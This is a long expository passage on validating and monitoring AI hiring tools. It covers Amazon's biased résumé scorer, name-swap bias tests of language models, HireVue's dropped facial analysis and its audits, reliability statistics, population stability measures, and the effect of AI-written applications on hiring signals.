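Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 in each group would do the job well. Recruiters hire 24 of the capable men but only 12 of the capable women. A model trained on these decisions treats six capable men and 18 capable women as unsuitable. More records of the same recruiters' decisions won't help, because they contain the same mistake. If recruiters preferred men, the model that predicts their decisions most accurately will prefer men too.

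Earlier software may also have influenced the record. Webster cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives and senior HR leaders believed their applicant-tracking systems were unintentionally filtering out qualified candidates. An employer that trains a new model on past hiring decisions may be copying the old software's filtering as well as its recruiters' choices.

Performance reviews are closer to what an employer wants to predict, but they exist only for people it hired, and the managers who write them can be biased too. Length of service is another common choice, but Webster warns that it can disadvantage groups whose time in a job reflects wider conditions rather than how well they worked.

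### Comparing the model with chance

The simplest check for the less well-known fault in Amazon's model is to compare the model's ranking with a random one. The employer takes the model's top 50 applicants for a job and 50 drawn at random, mixes the files and asks experienced recruiters, who can't see the scores, to mark each person as qualified or not. If 10% of all applicants are qualified, the random 50 should include about five qualified people. If the model were no better than chance, its top 50 would include ten or more only about once in 40 tries.

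With 500 models, though, about 12 useless ones would reach that mark by luck. The employer therefore has to test the successful models again on new files. On average, fewer than one useless model would pass both tests.

A model can also beat chance without identifying better candidates. If the employer measures success by past hires, picking applicants who wrote "executed" beats a random ranking, because 19.3% of them were hired, compared with 17% of all applicants. But using that verb is no evidence of ability. New judgments from recruiters are a better standard, but recruiters may share the old preferences, and they too judge applicants from their résumés.

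The files should include some difficult cases. Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms in 13 versions, and all 13 gave different ratings to a highly qualified, a well qualified and an underqualified applicant. But in a second experiment, using résumés that did not fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords, several models that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Webster used free consumer products, so the results can't be applied directly to the hiring software vendors sell, but they show why a tool can pass an easy test and still screen applicants poorly.

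### Testing on a later year

An employer with ten years of records can train a model on the first eight, choose the cut-off using the ninth and test the model once on the tenth. Developers often split records at random instead, which puts applications from the same year, and sometimes from the same person, into both the training and the test data. The choice of split can greatly change the test result. The Boston sepsis network predicted fairly well when all years were mixed together, but barely better than guessing when it was trained on early patients and tested on the latest ones.

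Amazon had particular reason to test this way because its old résumés came from a much smaller company. Its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the Reuters report.

Testing the model on a later year's hiring decisions will not expose a bias that lasts. If recruiters preferred men in the tenth year as much as in the first eight, "executed", a word more common on men's résumés, will still predict whom they hire, and using it will raise the model's test score. The test also can't detect changes that happened after the tenth year.

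### Swapping details in identical résumés

An employer can test whether particular words affect a résumé's score by changing only those words. For Amazon's models, a tester could have replaced "women's chess club captain" with "chess club captain", or a women's college with a comparable mixed one. Any difference between the two scores would have to come from the change. Economists have long used the same method to test human recruiters, sending out matched applications under different names.

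Gao and colleagues tested language models with pairs of candidate profiles. They gave each model a profile and the employer, title, location and date from a real job posting, then asked whether to arrange a phone screen, yes or no. In the race test, the profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. A separate test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

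In most pairs, both candidates got the same decision, so the gap comes from the pairs where the decisions differed. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white-named candidate advanced in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate advanced in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, so white-named candidates' advancement rate was 2.1 percentage points higher.

| Model | Released | Share advanced in race test | Race gap, percentage points | Sex gap, percentage points |
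|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.1 in favor of white names | 1.9 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | 5.8 in favor of women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.0 in favor of Black names | 0.8 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.0 in favor of Black names | 2.1 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |

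The same percentage-point gap matters more when few people advance. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, so a man's chance was roughly a fifth lower. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nine candidates in ten, which makes it a poor screener whatever its bias. It is also the only model from 2023 in the study, so the reported reversal between older and newer models depends heavily on it. The models received a job title but no description, so the test doesn't show how they would screen candidates against detailed requirements.

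A name swap would have missed much of what went wrong at Amazon. The "executed" scorer advances 50% of men and 10% of women, but a test that changed only the names on résumés would find no gap. The tester also has to change activities, colleges and writing style, and can only change details that somebody has thought of.

The choice of names also affects the result, because a name can suggest class or region as well as sex or race. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, therefore scored each one under twelve male and twelve female names. Testers also need to combine characteristics. In an experiment described in *Can AI Judge You?*, several language models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names, a pattern that a test of race alone, averaged over men and women, could hide. The same paper cites an audit in which ties and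 the order of the candidates affected the results about as much as the demographic details. Gao and colleagues avoided the order problem by showing one candidate at a time, but they used only one wording of the prompt.

Swap tests also take a lot of effort, and Amazon would have had 500 models to test. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a tester needs dozens of matched résumés for each family of jobs and has to repeat the work whenever the vendor retrains the model.

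### Predicting sex from the score

An employer can look for proxies without guessing which words reveal an applicant's sex. It can use the model to score past applicants whose sex it knows, without including their sex in the model's input, and then check how well the scores separate men from women. The AUC, used earlier for sepsis, can measure this. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half.

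If a tester pairs men and women at random, the "executed" scorer rates the man higher 45% of the time and the two tie 50% of the time. That gives an AUC of 0.70, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance, so this check finds the bias that the name swap missed.

A high value doesn't prove discrimination, because the men in a given set of applicants may have more of the experience the job requires. The employer can compare men and women with similar qualifications, provided the job really needs them. A value of 0.5 can also mislead, because a scorer may mark down older women and favor younger ones, and the two effects may cancel out. Some applicants don't state their sex, and those who do may differ from the rest. After launch, the employer can monitor selection rates to see whether a gap appears in its actual decisions.

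Random scores would pass this check and, apart from chance differences, the swap test. Webster calls the general problem an "illusion of neutrality", in which a tool seems fair because it can't tell candidates apart. A biased model can also pass the accuracy checks, which compare it with chance and test it on a later year, if those checks treat biased hiring decisions as correct. An employer that ran only the fairness checks or only the accuracy checks could have missed one of the two faults in Amazon's scorer.

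### What Amazon built next

One of Dastin's sources said Amazon kept using a "much-watered down version" of the system for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. That task is far easier to check, because two profiles either belong to the same person or they don't. Another source said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

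In 2022 the news site Recode reported on a leaked 2021 Amazon paper about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to the recruiting publication ERE (2022), the system looked for applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing employees. It was meant to send promising applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs straight to an interview, without involving a recruiter. Training on high performers improves on copying past hiring, but the training data still leaves out everyone Amazon never hired.

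The paper claimed that the model's precision was "comparable to that of the manual process" and that there was no evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that one group is selected at a substantially lower rate than the most-selected group. Precision is the share of people a model advances who turn out to be suitable. It doesn't count suitable people the model missed, and ERE doesn't report how Amazon decided who was suitable.

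Amazon describes a similar arrangement in an undated article on its website. For some types of role, machine learning advances certain candidates without a résumé review, and recruiters read all the other applications. This is safer than automatic rejection because a person still sees every résumé the model doesn't advance. But it can be unfair if interview places are limited. Used this way, the "executed" scorer would let half the men skip the résumé review but only a tenth of the women. Amazon says it studies the effects on different groups before launching a tool and monitors results by gender and race afterwards, but the article includes no figures for either.

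In another article, Amazon reports that candidates who reached an interview after its AI job-matching software identified them were 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews. The figure leaves out everyone who never reached an interview, and it measures interviewers' approval rather than later job performance.

In April 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering an interviewing product to other employers. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes AI agents that interview candidates by voice, give them tests and score them. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* says the product was informed by technology Amazon uses to hire hundreds of thousands of associates a year. It is aimed at mass recruitment, such as holiday hiring, for which Amazon itself took on about 250,000 people in 2025, according to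 Reuters' *Amazon Unveils Humanized AI Agent for Mass Hiring* (2026). None of these sources reports a technical link between the product and the 2014 scorer.

Quartz (2026) reports that recruiters using Connect Talent see scores and anonymized transcripts without names or résumés. This prevents a recruiter from reacting to a name, but it does not remove proxies from the interview that the software scores, because a candidate's choice of words can still hint at sex or background, as "executed" did. To test for this, AWS or an employer could have people with different voices and accents read the same answers, then reword the answers without changing their content. AWS gave no results from such tests in its announcement.

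## Checking that a score measures something stable: HireVue's facial analysis and personality tests

HireVue, a Utah company that sells video-interview software, scored applicants from recordings of their answers. For several years, some of its models used applicants' facial movements, but in 2020 it stopped including them in new models. An employer buying such a product needs to know whether each input improves the prediction and whether the same person would get a similar score on another day.

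### From a recording to a score

HireVue added automated scoring to its interview software in 2014. According to The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019), more than 100 employers were using it five years later, and it had analyzed more than a million job seekers. A standard interview lasted 30 minutes and had about six questions. The software could extract up to 500,000 data points from the candidate's words, voice and facial movements.

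To fit a model to a particular job, HireVue had the employer's current staff, both strong and weak performers, take the same interview. It matched their recordings with measures such as sales or how quickly they resolved customers' calls. New candidates who looked and sounded like the better performers scored higher, and the software sorted candidates into a high, medium or low tier. Employers could still pursue people in the low tier, but Hilton's head of recruitment said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the candidates the system ranked highly.

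HireVue's formulas are secret, but academics have built similar models and published the details. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, turned each recording into three sets of numbers. They transcribed the speech and counted single words, two-word phrases and words from standard categories. They measured features of the voice such as pitch, loudness and the length of silences. They also recorded the position of the head and the strength of 19 facial "action units", small movements such as raising an eyebrow. A regression then gave each number a weight, with many weights at or near zero, and the score was the weighted sum.

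HireVue also sells pre-built assessments, which don't use a client's own performance data. They score general competencies such as adaptability or communication, and the benchmark is the score a trained human reviewer or a psychometric test would give.

### The complaint and the removal

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, HireVue's denial that it used facial recognition was deceptive because the Commission's definition of that term includes software that analyzes a face to predict expression or emotion. EPIC also called it unfair to score people with secret, unproven algorithms that they could not meaningfully challenge. Kahn's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that HireVue maintained it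 had done nothing illegal.

SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, dates the removal of facial analysis to March 2020. HireVue announced on January 12, 2021, alongside the results of an outside audit, that it had removed visual analysis from all *new* assessments (HireVue, 2021). It removed facial features from existing models only when they came up for annual review, and ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists that work as still under way in mid-December. A model reviewed just before the change could therefore have kept scoring faces until early 2021.

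HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because software had become much better at analyzing language, so visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, was franker about the public reaction in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021): "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern."

Critics thought HireVue had never shown that facial analysis worked. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that the technology had "never been an independently and scientifically validated predictor" of ability or success in a role. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression, told The Washington Post that software was good at detecting movements but poor at working out what they meant. For example, people scowl when they are concentrating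 as well as when they are angry.

Facial analysis may have helped until another part of the model improved and made it redundant, as HireVue claims, or it may never have worked, as critics argue. HireVue published research supporting its decision, but a vendor's own study is not the independent validation Hickok meant. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 95* classifies the case as a specification fault, meaning that the system did not do what its designers intended, rather than a failure to cope with changed conditions. That agrees with the critics, but the entry draws on the complaint and news reports and adds no new test.

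HireVue's software continued to score candidates' recorded answers without facial analysis. Parker told Wired that HireVue had helped screen more than 6 million videos in the previous year, though in some cases it only transcribed the answers. EPIC (2021) objected that the company would still analyze speech, intonation and behavior, with similar risks to privacy and fairness. HireVue had repaired its product by removing one input, so a list of withdrawn AI systems should not count it as a full withdrawal.

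### What the audit covered

In 2019 HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit, though it said it was looking into one. The following April and May it brought in ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA examined one use of the product, pre-built assessments for early-career jobs. In that use, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

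ORCAA's auditors asked HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail them. They then read the company's documentation and agreed on a list of fixes with it. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

HireVue quoted that line in its announcement and called the audited case representative. ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. The audit also left out custom assessments, which predict a client's own measures of performance. Parker told SHRM that HireVue had thousands of customized models and that they were not interchangeable, so a good result for the pre-built models is weak evidence about the custom ones.

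ORCAA examined whether the software gave the competency scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It did not test whether high scorers did better at work, and it relied on HireVue's own account of how the fixes were progressing.

One of those fixes may not have helped the candidates it affected. The software had set aside about 5% of videos because they contained too little to score, and a person reviewed them instead. This happened more often to some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them. This closed the gap between groups in how often a person reviewed their videos. But the software could easily give a very short answer a low score, and ORCAA's account includes no figures for how these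 candidates fared afterwards.

In a second audit, Landers (2021), an industrial psychologist, compared HireVue's methods with best practice in his field. HireVue says he interviewed its science team and read close to 1,000 pages of documentation. Such a review can reveal a badly designed procedure, but an employer would still need to compare its own candidates' scores with their later job performance.

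### Testing whether an input adds anything

Psychologists usually express a score's validity as its correlation with a later measure of performance. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in people's performance that the score accounts for.

An employer or vendor can test whether facial data improves a model's predictions by fitting the model with and without it, then comparing how well the two versions predict the job performance of people whose data wasn't used in the fitting. Suppose 1,000 employees have taken the interview and have performance records. The tester fits both versions on data from 800 of them and tests both on the other 200. In this invented example, the version using words and voice explains 20% of the variance in performance among the 200, and the version that also uses facial data explains 21%. Adding facial data therefore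 raises the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.45 to 0.46.

The comparison has to use new people because extra inputs nearly always seem to improve predictions for the people used to fit the model. Hickman and colleagues summarized each of their 19 action units in four ways, which makes 76 numbers. If a tester added 76 inputs of pure noise to an ordinary regression fitted to 800 people, the variance explained among those 800 would rise from 0.20 to nearly 0.28, but it would fall among new people.

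A gain of 0.01 could also be luck. With 200 people in the test, chance alone can easily move either figure by 0.05. The difference between the two versions is steadier than either figure if the tester tries both on the same people, because the versions then share most of that luck. Repeating the test with a different 200 people held back each time is still worthwhile. Hickman and colleagues similarly split their interviews into ten parts and tested on each part in turn.

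The test also depends on what the model predicts. If the outcome is a rating by someone who watched the same video, facial data may improve the prediction only because raters like people who smile. Facial data would then pass the test without helping the employer predict job performance.

Even a real gain may not be worth the problems that come with it. ORCAA reports a worry that the software would flag candidates with head or face coverings for human review more often than others, with unknown effects on their chances. Parker made this kind of judgment when he said the value "wasn't worth the concern", though he seems to have been weighing public concern more than the effect on particular candidates.

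### How much the face contributed

HireVue and its staff gave several figures for this, and at first sight they are impossible to reconcile.

| Where the figure appeared | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, citing HireVue | 10% to 30% | Share of a candidate's score based on facial expressions |
| The Washington Post, from HireVue's chief psychologist | Up to 29% | Share of a candidate's score based on facial movements |
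| Kahn, from HireVue's chief data scientist | About 0.25% | Contribution of nonverbal data to predictive power in most cases |
| Kahn, from the same person | 4% | The same, for roles with a lot of customer contact |

The 2019 figures describe how much of the score came from the face, while the 2021 figures describe how much nonverbal data improved the prediction. It isn't clear whether the nonverbal data includes tone of voice. An input can make up a large share of the score but add very little to the prediction if it mostly repeats another input. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely".

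A simple model shows how much this explanation can account for. Suppose the best-fitting score gives 70% of its weight to the words and 30% to the face, with both measured on the same scale. If their correlation is 0.9, dropping the face and refitting the model loses less than 2% of the variance explained. If it is a little under 0.8, the loss is 4%, which matches the figure for customer-facing jobs. For the loss to be only 0.25%, the correlation would have to be about 0.99, meaning that face and words were practically the same measurement.

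The figures more likely describe different models. The 29% was a maximum, and by 2021 HireVue had better language software. In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. If so, a model that based close to 30% of the score on visual analysis weighted it too heavily. Hickman and colleagues had also noticed that vendors made conflicting statements about how much words, voice and face each contributed.

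An employer should ask the vendor what share of the score comes from each input and how much prediction worsens when the vendor removes that input, along with how each number is defined. Candidates can use the first number to see what the software is judging, and the employer can use the second to decide whether it needs the input at all.

### Giving the same person the test twice

A score has to be reasonably stable before it can predict anything. Researchers measure this stability, called test-retest reliability, by giving people the same test twice and correlating the results. A perfectly stable score gives a correlation of 1 and a random one gives 0.

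*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, gives the best figures for HireVue's later models. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The team built models for 15 competencies from real applicants' interviews and found an average test-retest correlation of 0.72.

They describe a correlation of 0.72 as good, and it compares well with human interviews. Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which scores from interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35, although a year leaves more time for people to change. Personality questionnaires do better, at 0.63 to 0.83 over six years. But even at 0.72, if scores follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass, about 24% would get the opposite result on a second attempt. At a correlation of 0.3, about 40% would.

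Liff and colleagues compared their scores with job performance in five organizations and found an average correlation of 0.24, so the scores explain about 6% of the variance in performance. At that correlation, roughly 58% of people with above-average scores would be above-average performers, compared with 42% of those with below-average scores. The figure probably understates the true relationship, because it isn't corrected for noise in performance ratings or for employers having ratings only for the people they hired. The scores predict performance better than chance, but much too weakly to justify certainty about any one candidate. By the usual correction, a perfectly repeatable version of the same score would still reach only about 0.28, so instability is not the main reason the prediction is weak.

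Different competencies also had an average correlation of 0.58, not far below the 0.66 between the software's score and human ratings of the same competency. A report card that lists adaptability and dependability separately may therefore partly repeat one general impression.

These models used only the text of the answers. Liff and colleagues cite earlier findings that nonverbal inputs can widen the gaps between groups, that some models using facial images work less well for people with darker skin, and that applicants may dislike being judged on their expressions. In its January 2021 announcement, HireVue had given only the lack of added value as its reason for dropping facial analysis.

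Hickman and colleagues tested whether software could assess personality from video, using 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of personality had an average correlation of about 0.40 with such ratings of new people. For models trained on people's descriptions of themselves, the average correlation was about 0.12. When 99 students repeated the interview an average of about 16 days later, the models trained on interviewers' ratings had mixed reliability, and those trained on self-descriptions showed little evidence of reliability.

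People's ratings of themselves already disagreed with interviewers' ratings of them. For conscientiousness, the correlation between the two was only 0.09. Software trained on the interviewers' ratings learns how conscientious somebody seems during a few minutes on camera. That may be useful for hiring a receptionist, but most employers would take a "conscientiousness" score to mean something else.

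Some vendors also let employers write their own questions for a model trained on answers to different questions. New questions produce different answers, so employers who do this create a distribution shift from the first day of use. Before launch, they should ask the vendor for the model's results on the questions they plan to use.

### Changing things that should not matter

Software usually gives the same file the same score twice, so repeating the scoring shows very little about whether the score measures something stable. A swap test like the ones used on résumés is a better check, and it can change much more than names and words.

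Researchers at New York University tested the stability of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from résumés and online profiles. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) submitted the same people's material to each product in different forms and compared the scores. Crystal often gave a different personality for the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Humantic AI linked résumés to other profiles it held, often wrongly, and the link persisted. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test. They could conclude this without settling whether personality predicts success at work, because a valid score should not depend on the file format.

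Journalists have run similar tests on interview software. In 2021 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a product called Retorio by having an actress give the same answers while changing her appearance. Her personality scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared behind her. The same year, in MIT Technology Review, Hilke Schellmann and Sheridan Wall described tests of two other products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. Schellmann, who also worked on the New York University audit, answered the English interview questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English competence, and MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job.

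These small demonstrations didn't involve HireVue, and they can't show how often a product goes wrong. But a single case is enough to disprove a claim that a system ignores backgrounds or measures English. As with résumé scorers, a product that can't tell candidates apart could pass the other tests. The German test catches this fault because it changes something that *should* affect the score, and testers also need to include a check of this kind.

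ORCAA's audit gives an example of a word choice that should not affect a candidate's score ("soda" or "pop") and one that perhaps should ("client" or "customer"). HireVue told the auditors it had made its models less sensitive to arbitrary word choices. An employer could easily check this by changing such words in transcripts and scoring them again.

### Accents, disability and the transcript

HireVue's *HV 2025 AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says the company routinely has third parties audit its tools. It can still be hard to establish what a given client's model scores. Of two undated versions of a HireVue help page, one says the software scores only language-based data, while the other says voice tone, facial expressions and eye movements are also key. One version is presumably out of date, and an employer that relied on it would misinform its candidates. Employers should get a written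 list of the inputs to their own model.

If the software scores only words, the score depends on the transcript. Parker told SHRM that HireVue does not analyze accents or diction. An accent can still affect the score if it causes speech-recognition errors, because the model then scores words the candidate never said. When ORCAA reported its audit, HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet examined regional accents, and it was still working with its transcription vendor on how accents affect scores. Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that it was harder to know whether something like a stutter affected the results.

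In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint in Colorado against HireVue and the software company Intuit. Its client, a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, had sought a promotion and asked for human captioning in a HireVue video interview. According to the complaint, Intuit refused, turned her down and advised her to practice "active listening". The complaint argues that automatic speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for people whose English differs from the standard kind. Both companies denied the claims, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. If HireVue is right, the dispute is about access to a video interview rather than about scoring. (Other legal claims over hiring software come later.)

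Some candidates never get a score. HireVue says that quiet audio, background noise or too few words can make a transcript unusable, and that a problem with one question stops the whole interview from being scored. It also says it does not score interviews answered in sign language, which some employers allow. Human review may well be fairer to these candidates, but only if someone does it. Where recruiters work down a ranked list, a candidate without a score can be left waiting, so the employer should record how long unscored candidates wait and how many advance.

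For everyone else, an employer can measure the effect of transcription directly by taking a sample of interviews from speakers with different accents and speech impairments, having a person correct the automatic transcripts, and asking the vendor to score both versions. If a candidate gets 55 on the automatic transcript and 63 on the corrected one, transcription errors lowered that person's score by eight points. If the errors lowered scores by an average of eight points in one group and one point in another, the employer would have a reason to stop scoring automatic transcripts, even if the model treats the written words of both groups the same way.

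## Monitoring applications, scores and job outcomes

Tests before launch can only use the files an employer already has. Once the screener is running, the employer can compare new applications and scores with the old ones on any day, but it has to wait months to learn how the people it hired perform, and it normally learns nothing about the people it rejected. The employer therefore has to combine quick checks, which reveal little about validity, with slower and more expensive ones that measure it.

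### The population stability index

Banks face the same delay. A lender that approves 100 loans with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year expects five defaults, but it can't count them until the year is over. Meanwhile, it checks whether its current customers still resemble those in the data behind the model. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) compare the measures lenders use for this. The most common is the population stability index, or PSI:

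PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

To use it on a hiring model, an employer divides the scores into bands, records the share of applicants in each band at launch, and later compares those shares with the current ones. Suppose 25% of applicants scored low at launch, 50% in the middle and 25% high, and the shares are now 15%, 45% and 40%.

| Score band | Share at launch | Share now | Difference | ln(now / launch) | Contribution |
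|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| High | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.127 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another.

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The example's PSI of about 0.13 is a small change. But the rule uses the same thresholds for any number of applicants or bands, and both numbers affect how large the PSI gets by chance. With 100 new applicants and three bands, chance alone pushes the PSI above about 0.06 one time in twenty. With 100 new applicants and ten bands, that limit is about 0.17, so a PSI of 0.13 would be unremarkable. With 10,000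 applicants and ten bands, the limit is below 0.002.

The formula can also fail for jobs with few applicants, because it gives infinity if any band is empty. With 50 applicants and ten equally likely bands, at least one band will be empty by chance about one time in twenty.

An employer can use simulation to work out a PSI limit for its own number of applicants, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain. It draws a simulated group of applicants, the same size as the real one, using the shares at launch, and calculates the PSI. It repeats this thousands of times and finds the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This separates chance variation from real change, but someone still has to decide how much real change matters.

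Other measures can give a different result on the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average of the changes in each band, weighted towards the larger bands, and treat anything above 0.1 as a practically significant difference. The example scores 0.19, although the PSI classes it as a small change. They also suggest adding up the smaller of the old and new shares in each band, which here gives 15% + 45% + 25% = 85%. This may be the easiest figure to explain to a hiring manager, because it means the old and new distributions overlap by 85%.

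### Stable scores and a failing screener

Scores can stay stable while the applicants change. If new applicants have less experience but better test results, the two changes may offset each other in the score. The employer should therefore also calculate the PSI for the main inputs, such as years of experience, the source of the application and the number of blank fields. The employer also can't tell from an alarm whether the people have changed or only the way it records them. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on everybody for marketing purposes. If a model counts recent checks as a sign of risk, every customer then looks riskier, even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

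A real failure can also produce a low PSI. In the worked example of the screener that received three times as many applications, the share of applicants who passed fell from 38% to 26%. With two bands, pass and fail, the PSI is 0.07, which counts as no substantial change under the rule of thumb. Yet the share of suitable people among those who passed had halved, from 63% to 31%. More bands might have given a higher figure, but the index would still not measure suitability. For the same reason, it can't detect that a confident voice no longer matters after a call centre moves from telephone to chat.

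### Statistical tests for a change

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the old and new applicants came from the same population. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common choice for scores, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example above, 75% of applicants scored low or middle at launch and 60% do now, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

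With enough data, such a test detects differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine 100,000 old and 100,000 new customers, with the share of men rising from 50% to 50.5%. Their version of the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change by the usual standard, but the PSI is only 0.0001. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also works only for values with a natural order, such as scores, and not for categories such as the website an applicant came from. For unordered categories, an employer can use a chi-square test.

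These tests usually examine one feature at a time and can miss a new combination of familiar features. To check all the features together, an employer can train a second model to distinguish old applications from new ones. If its AUC is close to 0.5 on applications that weren't used in training, the model can't distinguish the two groups. Résumés can easily distort this test because their dates reveal when they were written. One that lists a job in 2026 can't have come from 2024. The employer has to remove the dates first, along with anything else that would identify the period without affecting the score.

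### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

An employer can also estimate accuracy from the scores alone, but only by assuming that something about the outcomes has stayed the same.

One method is to average the model's scores for the applicants who pass. This estimates the share who are suitable if scores matched outcomes at launch, so that, for example, 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 proved suitable. The method works under covariate shift, provided the scores are also accurate for the new kinds of applicant. It fails when the chance that a given applicant is suitable has changed. In the example with three times the applications, 63% of those who passed at launch were suitable. An employer that kept giving each applicant who passed a 63% chance would still estimate 63% after the surge, when the true figure was 31%.

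Another method works backwards from the pass rate. Suppose the employer knows from launch that the screener passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones. If 26% of all applicants now pass, the share p who are suitable must satisfy

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26

which gives p = 10%. That is the right answer, since 300 of the 3,000 applicants were suitable. The method works here because only the mix of suitable and unsuitable people has changed.

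The formula fails badly if unsuitable applicants learn how to pass the screener. Suppose 30% of applicants are suitable, as at launch, but the screener now passes 30% of the unsuitable ones instead of 20%. The overall pass rate rises to 45%, and the formula gives 42% as the share of suitable applicants. The employer would conclude that its applicants had improved and that 74% of those passing were suitable. The true figure is 53%, down from 63% at launch. The employer can't tell from applications and scores which assumption is right, so these estimates are useful for deciding where to look first but can't replace data on job outcomes.

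### Applications written with AI

Writing tools make that last failure more likely. Tailoring an application carefully used to take effort, and applicants who made the effort were often better workers. If software can produce the same text in seconds, a screener may keep giving tailored applications higher scores after tailoring has stopped predicting who will do the job well.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short pieces of work. The data covers about 61,000 job postings and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal.

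Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade how well each proposal fitted the job. It scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the details of the posting and whether the English was clear. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. The website's click records also showed how long most workers had spent on an application.

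| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as a clearly better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | None |

In the table, a "clearly better" proposal is one that scored one standard deviation higher. Employers still preferred such proposals in 2024, though much less strongly, even though the scores no longer predicted which hired workers would finish the job with five stars. The 2024 estimate of that prediction comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but a sample that size makes it unlikely that the chance of a five-star finish differed by more than about half a percentage point for each point of score.

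Time spent on the application still predicted success almost as well as before, but the connection between time and text had broken. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower. The proposals didn't all look alike, since their scores were more spread out than before. Employers appear to have relied more on workers' reputations instead, as a clearly better reputation became equivalent to a price cut of about $46, up from about $28.

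When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without written signals, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures describe an extreme case in a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so they don't measure what happened afterwards. The observed results come from one website, where a typical proposal took a minute or two to write. A résumé may lose less of its value as a signal than a cover letter, because employers can verify the jobs and qualifications it lists.

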